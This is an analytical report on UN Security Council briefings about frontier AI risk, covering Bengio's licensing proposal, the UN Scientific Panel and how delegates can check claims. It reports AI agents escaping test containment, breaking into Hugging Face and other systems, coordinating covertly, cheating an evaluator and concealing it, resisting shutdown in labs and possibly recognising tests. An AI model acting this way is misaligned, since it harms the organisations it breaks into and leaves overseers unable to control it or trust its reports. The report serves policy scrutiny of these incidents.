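Her other aim was AI that serves all communities. She said the leading models do worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. She thought developers would have to rethink the training data, the goals they train for and the tests they use, because patching finished models would not fix these problems. To support this work, she asked governments to fund shared data and computing, exchanges between researchers in different countries, and risky research that companies avoid.

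Choi's argument depends on whether more efficient methods would spread power. Large companies can use these methods too, and may gain more from them than universities do because they have more computing power. Developers who train small models on the output of large ones, a common technique called distillation, depend on whoever trained the large models. Smaller AI would let more people use and adapt the technology, but the same few companies might still build the most capable systems.

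Neither Li nor Choi gave the Council any figures on concentration, although figures in the 2023 study by Nur Ahmed and colleagues on industry's lead in AI research would have supported both of them. Choi also did not discuss weapons or war, so the diplomats had to work out for themselves how her research agenda related to peace and security.

### Yoshua Bengio, 2025: capability without guarantees

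Bengio spoke just before Choi, by video link. His argument had three steps.

First, he said, AI was improving quickly. If past trends continued, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Progress might speed up as companies used AI for AI research. He added that nobody knew how fast future advances would come.

Second, scientists did not know how to design AI that would never harm people and would always follow instructions. He said an OpenAI study had concluded that hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, were unavoidable with known designs. He probably meant *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI had published that month. The paper explains why ordinary training leads to such errors, but it also argues that a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure. His example was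 therefore weaker than he suggested, though his general claim does not depend on it. He also gave the example of chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises.

Third, greater capability without such guarantees would create three risks:

1. A few companies, countries or individuals could gain disproportionate economic, political or military power.
2. Malicious users could get help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.
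3. AI systems could act against people's intentions and, in the extreme case, operate irreversibly outside anyone's control.

He thought the last possibility put humanity as a whole at risk, and asked governments to plan for such risks "even if their probability is small". His argument rests on the size of the harm, like the argument for insuring a house against fire. To decide how much to spend on prevention, governments would also need at least a rough probability.

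People who read only a summary may have misjudged his emphasis. The UN press release on the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, lists loss of control first, but in the transcript he began with concentration of power.

Bengio's remedies were partly technical. He called for much more research into safe AI and described Scientist AI, a system that his non-profit, LawZero, was developing. It was meant to be safe by design and to check whether other AI systems follow their safety specifications. Because governments may not trust each other, he also asked for technology to verify that countries keep their agreements on AI, as they had needed for nuclear weapons. He said researchers were working on both software and hardware for this. A year later, Amodei asked states to work out how to verify AI capabilities, which Bengio had already described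 as an open research problem.

Bengio's political requests were more general. He supported international red lines and said governments needed substantial visibility into AI development and control over it, so that companies did not make the important decisions in private. He did not propose a licence or say which authority would exercise this control.

### Yoshua Bengio, 2026: the race as a choice

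A year later, Bengio was much more direct. His speech, which he published that day as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, began with the AI agents that had escaped their containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said these actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". This is a fair description of the break-ins, which would be illegal in most countries, though a court trying a person would also have to consider intent.

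He then said that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions", and instead explained that they were locked in a race to make AI even more powerful. Altman and Amodei were due to speak after him. In the published accounts of their speeches, both acknowledged the danger and promised tests, standards and restraint, but neither claimed to know how to guarantee that a much more capable system would stay under control.

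Bengio also addressed the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. He told members that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He did not name the experts, but the Scientific Panel he co-chairs had published its own assessment of the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, so he may have been including his colleagues.

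He mainly argued that the race was the result of the companies' own choices and "is not a law of nature". The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he replied that they could. Altman partly agreed, since he too denied that OpenAI was trapped.

The companies' defence has some merit, however. Even if every company chooses freely to race, any one of them may find it hard to stop alone. Bengio seems to have recognised this, because he immediately added that "we shouldn't count on it". He wanted rules that would apply to every developer, so that being careful would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

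### How the licences would work

Bengio described his licensing proposal in only a few sentences. He set out these duties for developers of frontier AI:

- Before training a system, they must demonstrate to independent experts that it is safe to train.
- Before deploying it, they must demonstrate that it is safe to deploy.
- They must monitor and report all security incidents.
- They must carry liability insurance.

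The most natural reading is that each of these would be a condition of the licence, though he did not say so outright. He also wanted any company "developing and hosting" such systems to show the public that the systems are safe. Taken literally, this would cover Hugging Face and any other company that makes other developers' powerful models available.

In his own text, Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI itself and gave medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as models to follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, wrote that Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI in areas like these, which would limit the rule to certain uses. Bengio also did not ask the Security Council to issue the licences.

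The three fields work differently, and each would suggest a different system for AI.

| Field | What regulators usually approve | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A drug, after clinical trials and before sale | A finished model, before release |
| Aviation | An aircraft's design, and separately the airline that flies it | A model, and separately the company that runs it |
| Nuclear energy | A plant, often once before construction and again before operation | A training run before it starts, then the model before deployment |

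Nuclear energy fits his proposal best because it has the same two stages. The first stage matters because the incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, and a regulator that only checked models before release could have missed them. A reviewer who had to approve the training might at least have asked how the company planned to isolate the system while testing it. But it is hard to show that a model is safe before it exists, so the reviewer would have to judge it from earlier models, the training plan and the company's security.

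In all three fields, national or regional authorities issue the licences, while international bodies set common standards or carry out inspections. Bengio may have meant a similar arrangement for AI, but he did not name an authority. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reported three weeks later that he had joined an appeal for a global oversight body.

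He also did not say which models would need a licence, what would happen to models already in use, how to punish a company that trained one without permission, or how the rule would apply to open models.

The most important gap is that Bengio did not say how much proof of safety a developer would need to get a licence. He had told the Council in 2025 that nobody knew how to guarantee safe behaviour, and in 2026 that the companies had no convincing solutions. If a licence required such a guarantee, no frontier developer could qualify, and the licensing system would amount to a halt until the science improved. If regulators accepted less, as they do when they approve drugs with known side effects, some developers could continue. These two versions would have very different consequences for the three executives who spoke after him.

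Compulsory insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful, since insurers could charge reckless developers more. It would work best for harms of a familiar size, such as a break-in at another company. Many countries require nuclear operators to carry insurance but also cap what they must pay after an accident, because private insurers cannot cover the worst case. Insurers would be even less able to cover a loss of control that threatened all of humanity.

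Licences would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to satisfy reviewers before going ahead. The power that Amodei proposed in his June essay would instead let a government block a model it considered too dangerous. Licensing has also been proposed from within the industry. Altman suggested a licensing agency for the most capable AI to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, which gives critics of regulatory capture a reason for suspicion even when a professor makes the proposal.

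### From professor to co-chair

Bengio's position changed between his two appearances, as did his evidence and his tone.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main public role | Professor and chair of the International AI Safety Report | Professor and co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel |
| Main evidence | Trends in AI capability, a study and harm involving chatbots | What AI agents had done that summer |
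| Likelihood | Governments should prepare even for improbable dangers | The dangers are "real and imminent", though the future is uncertain |
| The companies | They should not make important decisions behind closed doors | They are taking reckless risks and could slow down |
| Main remedies | Research, verification, transparency and red lines | Licences, insurance, proof of safety and incident reports |

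His 2025 statement about likelihood was about extreme outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of control, and his 2026 statement was about the dangers from AI in general, so the two do not quite contradict each other. But a diplomat who heard both speeches would reasonably have concluded that he had become more alarmed.

Bengio's new role gave his words more official weight, though they already carried some in 2025. In the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), Britain's speaker that day named Bengio's report, which has its secretariat in the UK, as part of the UK's own work on AI. The Scientific Panel is closer to the UN, however, because the General Assembly created it to advise all member states.

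In 2025 Bengio told members which points came from the international report, and used "I believe" when he warned that AI might escape everyone's control. In 2026 he did not mention the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI or separate its findings from his own views. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. The Assembly had asked the Panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so the licensing proposal was Bengio's own.

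He had made a more measured statement as co-chair in July, when the Panel released its preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. He was describing what scientists know and leaving governments to decide how to respond.

In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why the distinction matters. He argues that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two. A government that dislikes licences might start to distrust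 the Panel's science because its co-chair campaigns for them. But a scientist who believes the danger is imminent has a strong reason to say what he would do about it. Bengio could have argued for licences and still protected the Panel's credibility by stating clearly when he was speaking for himself.

He also told the Council that science needed true independence from the companies. Two days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they make it harder for Bengio to rely on the word of unnamed independent experts. His own disclosure was also less complete than the year before. He said he was working towards AI that stays under human control, but this time he did not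 name LawZero.

### Where the researchers disagreed

Zeng and LeCun both told the Council that current AI did not understand the world. LeCun took this as a reason not to fear AI, while Zeng thought it made AI dangerous, because people might rely on a system that cannot grasp what it is doing. Bengio instead feared that AI would become capable enough to pursue goals its makers did not choose.

Li and Choi did not take a side in that dispute. They worried about people whom AI leaves out because their countries lack computers or because the models work badly in their languages. Those harms already exist, so taking them seriously doesn't require accepting a forecast about superintelligence. But equal access to AI would not protect a country from a system that nobody could stop.

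Li, Choi and Bengio all criticised the concentration of AI in a few hands, but they favoured different responses. Li and Choi wanted to spread the ability to build AI more widely. Bengio said in 2025 that countries should also share the benefits, but his main concern about concentration was that the owners of AI could dominate everyone else. He wanted strict control over who builds the most powerful systems.

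These aims could conflict. California and the European Union identify the most powerful models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, and a licensing authority would probably do the same. If Choi's research let developers build very capable AI with little data and computing, many more of them could do so without attracting a regulator's attention. Strict licences could also be too expensive for the universities and poorer countries that she and Li wanted to bring in.

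The proposals could also support each other. Bengio's licences would require many experts who are independent of AI companies and have enough computing power to test frontier models. Li's public research programmes and Choi's shared computing could help provide both. The Council had a chance to ask about this in September 2025, when Bengio and Choi spoke one after the other, but each read a statement and neither responded to the other's argument.

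## Checking what briefers say

Members of the Security Council usually can't test claims about frontier AI. Diplomats can buy access to a commercial model and see how well it programs or translates, but they can't examine unreleased models, switch off a released model's safeguards or read the logs of a test that went wrong. For that, they depend on the company or on someone it has given access.

Britain and the United States are better placed than some other members to check briefers' claims because they have government institutes that test frontier models. Liberia, Panama and Somalia, which were also on the Council in September 2026, have nothing comparable, so their delegations have to rely on what others publish. In the eight weeks before the French meeting, Anthropic, a British government institute, an outside evaluator and the UN's Scientific Panel all published accounts of AI agents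 that had gone beyond their limits.

Better access would not fully solve the problem, because a delegation could see everything a company sees and still not know whether an AI system is safe. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on a test of its behaviour may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

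### What a delegation can use

Five kinds of evidence were available in 2026, each with its own blind spots.

| Source | What its authors can see | What they may miss or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company incident reports | Full logs, the set-up of the test, unreleased models | Damage on other people's systems, and anything the company's own search overlooks |
| Reports by organisations that agents broke into | What the agents did on their systems | Why the agents did it, and what they did elsewhere |
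| Outside evaluators such as METR | Whatever the company shares, sometimes including internal data | Whatever the company withholds or asks them to cut |
| Government AI institutes | Models with safeguards switched off, sometimes before release | Training and internal use, unless the company agrees to show them |
| The Scientific Panel | Published research, company disclosures and outside investigations | Military AI, and company records that nobody has published |

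A government institute can run its own experiments, which makes it the best of these sources for a delegation whose government has one, but its tests can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported the incident itself on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

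The company and the institute both published further analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. The two expert teams had studied the same incident but could not settle which explanation was right. That question matters most to a government, because if the models recognised the test, their good results are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

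Outside evaluators can also compare companies, which an executive describing only one cannot do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. Google and Meta did not speak at the French meeting, so a delegate who wanted to know about their systems would have learned more from METR's report than from the meeting.

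### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is the only one of these sources that works for every UN member. The General Assembly created it with resolution 79/325 of August 2025 to write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and thematic briefs on new issues. These inform the Global Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Its members are to record where scientists agree and disagree without prescribing policy.

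The Panel's remit excludes military AI, so it cannot help a delegate check a claim about AI-assisted targeting or autonomous weapons. This is a large gap for the Security Council because those subjects dominated the 2025 debate.

The Panel has 40 members. Guterres proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told reporters that its members came from 37 countries and included physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

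Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel says that a secretariat under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, supports them but does not direct their scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. These rules protect members from UN officials better than from industry or its donors, because disclosing a tie doesn't remove it.

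#### The preliminary report of July 2026

The co-chairs presented the preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. She summed it up by saying that progress was accelerating, power was concentrating and control was not guaranteed.

For the first point, she cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The top score had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. For the second, she said the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. On control, Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the report: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." The members also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, though Ressa said this happened in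 laboratory settings.

Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to accept each one. This makes the report useful for checking a briefer. If a speaker's claim about AI's present risks matches the report, a government can't easily dismiss it as one professor's opinion. If the speaker goes further, the claim may still be right, but the delegate should ask what additional evidence supports it.

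The report was soon out of date. Bengio described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions but often get it only after the technology has changed. Eight days after he spoke, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

A reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Both co-chairs answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's job, and Bengio added that it would politicise the work. When he proposed licences to the Security Council twelve weeks later, he was therefore giving his own view rather than the Panel's.

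#### The first thematic brief

On 21 September, two days before the Council met, the Panel released an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio said in the press release that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

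The members said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. They considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. A state that wants the Council involved could use that remark, but it is a political judgement as much as a scientific finding.

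The brief also drew criticism from people who know the UN's work on AI, including Virginia Dignum, who had served on the Panel's predecessor. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the choice of case, the framing, the proposed solution and the Panel's own lack of openness. They argue that the Panel's members treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and paid too little attention to corporate liability, an established remedy.

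The criticism is fair about emphasis, since the members themselves called misalignment the graver concern. But they did name poor security as the default explanation, and the two explanations are compatible. Even if a company is at fault for securing a system poorly, the system's attempt to get past that security still needs explaining.

#### Two related bodies

The Panel's predecessor was the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its 39 members included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike the Panel, the Body was supposed to recommend policy. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

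The International AI Safety Report is closer to the Panel in method. Governments launched it at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, with the UN's climate panel as an inspiration, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel must also assess the technology's benefits and wider effects. All UN members could vote on who would sit on the Panel, but not on who would write the safety report. Bengio has led both, so a delegate should not treat their agreement as entirely independent confirmation.

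### Following one claim: the incidents of summer 2026

A delegate could trace most of what Bengio told the Council about the summer's AI agents back to its origin.

The original evidence about Hugging Face came from the two companies involved. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue's figure of about 17,600 actions matches a five-day forensic timeline from Hugging Face, as Stanciuc reports. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the agents did.

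Hugging Face was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI, so the two companies' agreement that the break-in happened is good evidence. But Hugging Face could not see what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI, or tell from its own timeline why they had attacked.

Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, then published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They described a hack lasting several days and confirmed that the agents had used the unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

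The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came next. According to its summary, the Panel's members drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. They found that no human had directed the individual steps. They also reported that the agents had communicated between test runs meant to stay separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The members contributed expert judgement and context, but the summary does not mention any forensic work of their own.

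Details can change as a story passes from one document to another. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News article, dates the hack of Hugging Face to between May and July. The Panel gave those dates for the agents' whole pattern of behaviour, including what they did inside OpenAI, but the intrusion at Hugging Face took five days. The article's figures from the brief, about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, also cover more than the attack on Hugging Face.

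Anthropic's incidents were separate from the British institute's case, and until September the public evidence for them came mainly from the company. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The same partner had built the tests in all four cases. In the British institute's case, the internet connection was intentional, and accounts that conflate the incidents can easily get this wrong.

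Company reports can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and announced three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the company found no further case of similar severity.

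A delegate who read only the July announcement would have had the wrong number, although nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding anything. The prospect of showing records to an outsider led to the discovery before the outsider had read them. The later search was far more thorough, but Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by models in the same family, so an independent check of a sample would be useful.

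By 23 September, then, the evidence for the main statements stood as follows.

| Statement | Who had direct evidence | Who else supported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | METR and the Panel |
| The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days | Hugging Face | Delangue repeated his own company's figure |
| They coordinated on an unauthorised message board | OpenAI | METR and the Panel |
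| They cheated in a test and tried to hide it | OpenAI | The Panel, using the companies' disclosures and METR's work |
| Claude models entered outside systems in four cases | Anthropic and the affected organisations | No outside review yet of all four |
| The dangers are "real and imminent" | Nobody, since this is partly a forecast | The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control |

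Bengio therefore had good evidence for what he said the agents had done. His statement that many independent experts had validated it needs qualifying. Dozens of experts had endorsed the account by then, but the named outside team that investigated the agents' behaviour had three people. When a briefer cites the Panel and the Panel cites METR, the Council is relying on one investigation, although it hears of two authorities.

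Neither the companies nor the Panel could promise that the list was complete. The members noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel's brief was about Hugging Face, and on the day of the meeting Australia disclosed another case, involving its health statistics database.

### Does Anthropic test its models and publish the risks?

Amodei told the Council that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes its risk reports. The publishing claim is easy to confirm. The company had released its second risk report in August, which runs 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on what the report means for cybersecurity.

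The report contained things a company might prefer not to advertise. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter that screens for dangerous requests. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, the sort of danger that Amodei proposed banning internationally.

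It is harder to judge whether the conclusions deserve trust. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment rests on several linked claims. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be highly capable of acting covertly, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It then argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It concedes that its models may be more capable of covert action, or notice tests more often, than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is hardly an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

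METR published its review of this argument on 20 October, nearly four weeks after the speech. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's main conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026.

They disagreed with much of the report's reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

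This review by outside experts found the risk low but the evidence inadequate, so two diplomats could quote it accurately and leave opposite impressions. The experts' reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters more than the rating, since a model that is safe because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as it improves. Amodei had just told the Council to expect enormous improvement within a year or two.

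METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. It covered the risk that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond people's ability to manage it. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February assessment of this risk had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests.

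METR did not see the same evidence each time, and Anthropic had different powers over what it published.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, 1 September | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Review on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report only | Redact it or veto publication, though it did neither |
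| Work on automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR (2026) gives the terms of the September check and says nobody paid it for the work. Access improved in October, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, with no company veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

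More access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that has asked the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave a diplomat little means of checking METR's conclusion.

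The value of that conclusion depends on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

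Gyges is right that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, can't stop a release or demand a document. The charge that METR's ties make its work worthless is less convincing, since a month later its reviewers published severe criticism of Anthropic even though the terms would have let the company block it. Their findings are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own assurance but weaker than an inspection by a regulator with legal powers.

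Amodei's statement is accurate about publication. METR's work also confirms that Anthropic tests at least some models extensively, but outsiders cannot confirm that it tests "every model" without knowing which unreleased models exist. His statement does not establish that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

### Questions for any briefer

A delegate can question a briefer in a national statement, in writing or in a private meeting, but the briefer doesn't have to answer.

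- Who holds the original records behind this claim, and who outside your organisation has read them?
- Could you edit, redact or block what those outsiders published, and did you?
- Which version of the model did they test, and do you now have a more capable one in use or in training?
- Is the risk low because the model lacks the ability to do harm, or because your safeguards would stop it?
- How would you know if the model had recognised the test and behaved better because of it?
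- What has an outsider found that your own checks missed?
- What test result would make you cancel a release?
- Which parts of your statement are established findings, which are forecasts, and on whose behalf are you making them?

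## How member states answered

Governments usually reply to a Council briefing with statements their officials wrote before the briefers spoke, so they can seldom respond to anything new. At the French meeting of September 2026, Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, came closest to replying directly. He said the company heads were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. The Council could not ignore them, he added, "because they are right", KSL reports.

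The permanent members split in an unusual way. Britain and France wanted international rules, while the United States and Russia resisted outside authority over AI, for different reasons. China supported global governance in general terms. The American position has changed the most since 2023, while China's and Russia's have hardly changed.

### The United States: from convener to opponent

At the first meeting, in July 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States was then willing to work on AI through the UN. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that December it convened the Council's second meeting. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international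 peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance and mentioned the resolution.

Donald Trump returned to office a month later. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to the United Nations press release, the American statement also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that it said endanger progress. The speech lasted less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

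The administration repeated the message outside the UN. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington in June 2026 that governments should treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability to contribute to breakthroughs without building every part of the technology at home.

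The break-ins of July 2026 did not change US policy. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the president attacking international oversight as Altman and Amodei headed to the UN to ask for it. At the Council, Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports.

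None of the four briefers is known to have asked the Council to order a pause, so Kratsios was partly answering a request that apparently nobody had made. Amodei had asked companies to slow down, and Bengio wanted licences that might stop particular projects. Kratsios's objection to a new governance structure was more relevant, since somebody would have to manage common standards and shared incident reports.

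His tone was somewhat milder than in 2025. In the reported extracts, he objected to where dialogue might lead but not to dialogue itself, and he did not call the danger imaginary. He also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits, which amounts to offering governments without their own AI industry access on American terms.

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. "Isolated" describes the administration's attitude to safety better than its attitude to international authority, which Russia shares. Several governments that want safeguards also do not want AI development to stop. Latvia's foreign minister said in 2025 that states "should not halt the progress", and Türkiye's deputy foreign minister said that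 work on responsible military AI should not hamper research, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

### China: global governance and the right to develop

In 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council that AI should stay safe and controllable and must not become a "runaway horse". He also accused unnamed developed countries of obstructing other states' technology in pursuit of dominance. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China nine months earlier.

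Chinese officials have kept both parts of that message. In October 2024 Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, called for a balance between development and security and raised the misuse of deepfakes, according to CGTN's *Chinese envoy urges balance between tech development and security*. A year later Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI and presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the way forward, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). At the French meeting Fu again asked for equal attention to development and security, 尚 and 谭 report.

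The appeal to "development" helps China argue against export controls on chips. If every country has a right to develop AI, the controls look like a breach of that right, and China can present its own complaint as one it shares with poorer states. China has also pursued the issue through diplomacy. In May 2026 Fu and Zambia's ambassador co-chaired a meeting at UN headquarters on helping countries build AI capacity, which drew more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

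The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That position is much weaker than agreeing to inspections. The briefers who asked for verification needed to know which outside tests Chinese developers would accept and who would carry them out, but no Chinese official specified either in the reported parts of these speeches.

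### Russia: national control and consensus

Russia has questioned the Council's role since 2023, but it has also used the meetings to make arguments about AI itself. In 2025 its delegate said that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and take over nearly 40% of jobs, citing the International Monetary Fund for the second figure. The Fund's estimate is that AI will affect about 40% of jobs, many of which it could make more productive. The delegate also said that advanced economies would gain most, and that the widening gap might cause social tension and new conflicts. Fei-Fei Li had raised a similar concern about inequality with the Council nine months before.

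In 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks first requires human control over AI, a point Altman and Bengio would accept. His conditions were national control and an inclusive, intergovernmental dialogue based on consensus.

Each condition limits what the briefers could get. Consensus lets any participant block a rule, and an intergovernmental process gives companies and researchers no vote. National control works poorly for incidents that cross borders, such as an American company's AI agent entering an Australian government database. Under Russia's approach, Australia would have to rely on the US government to control the company, or on whatever Australia could enforce within its own borders.

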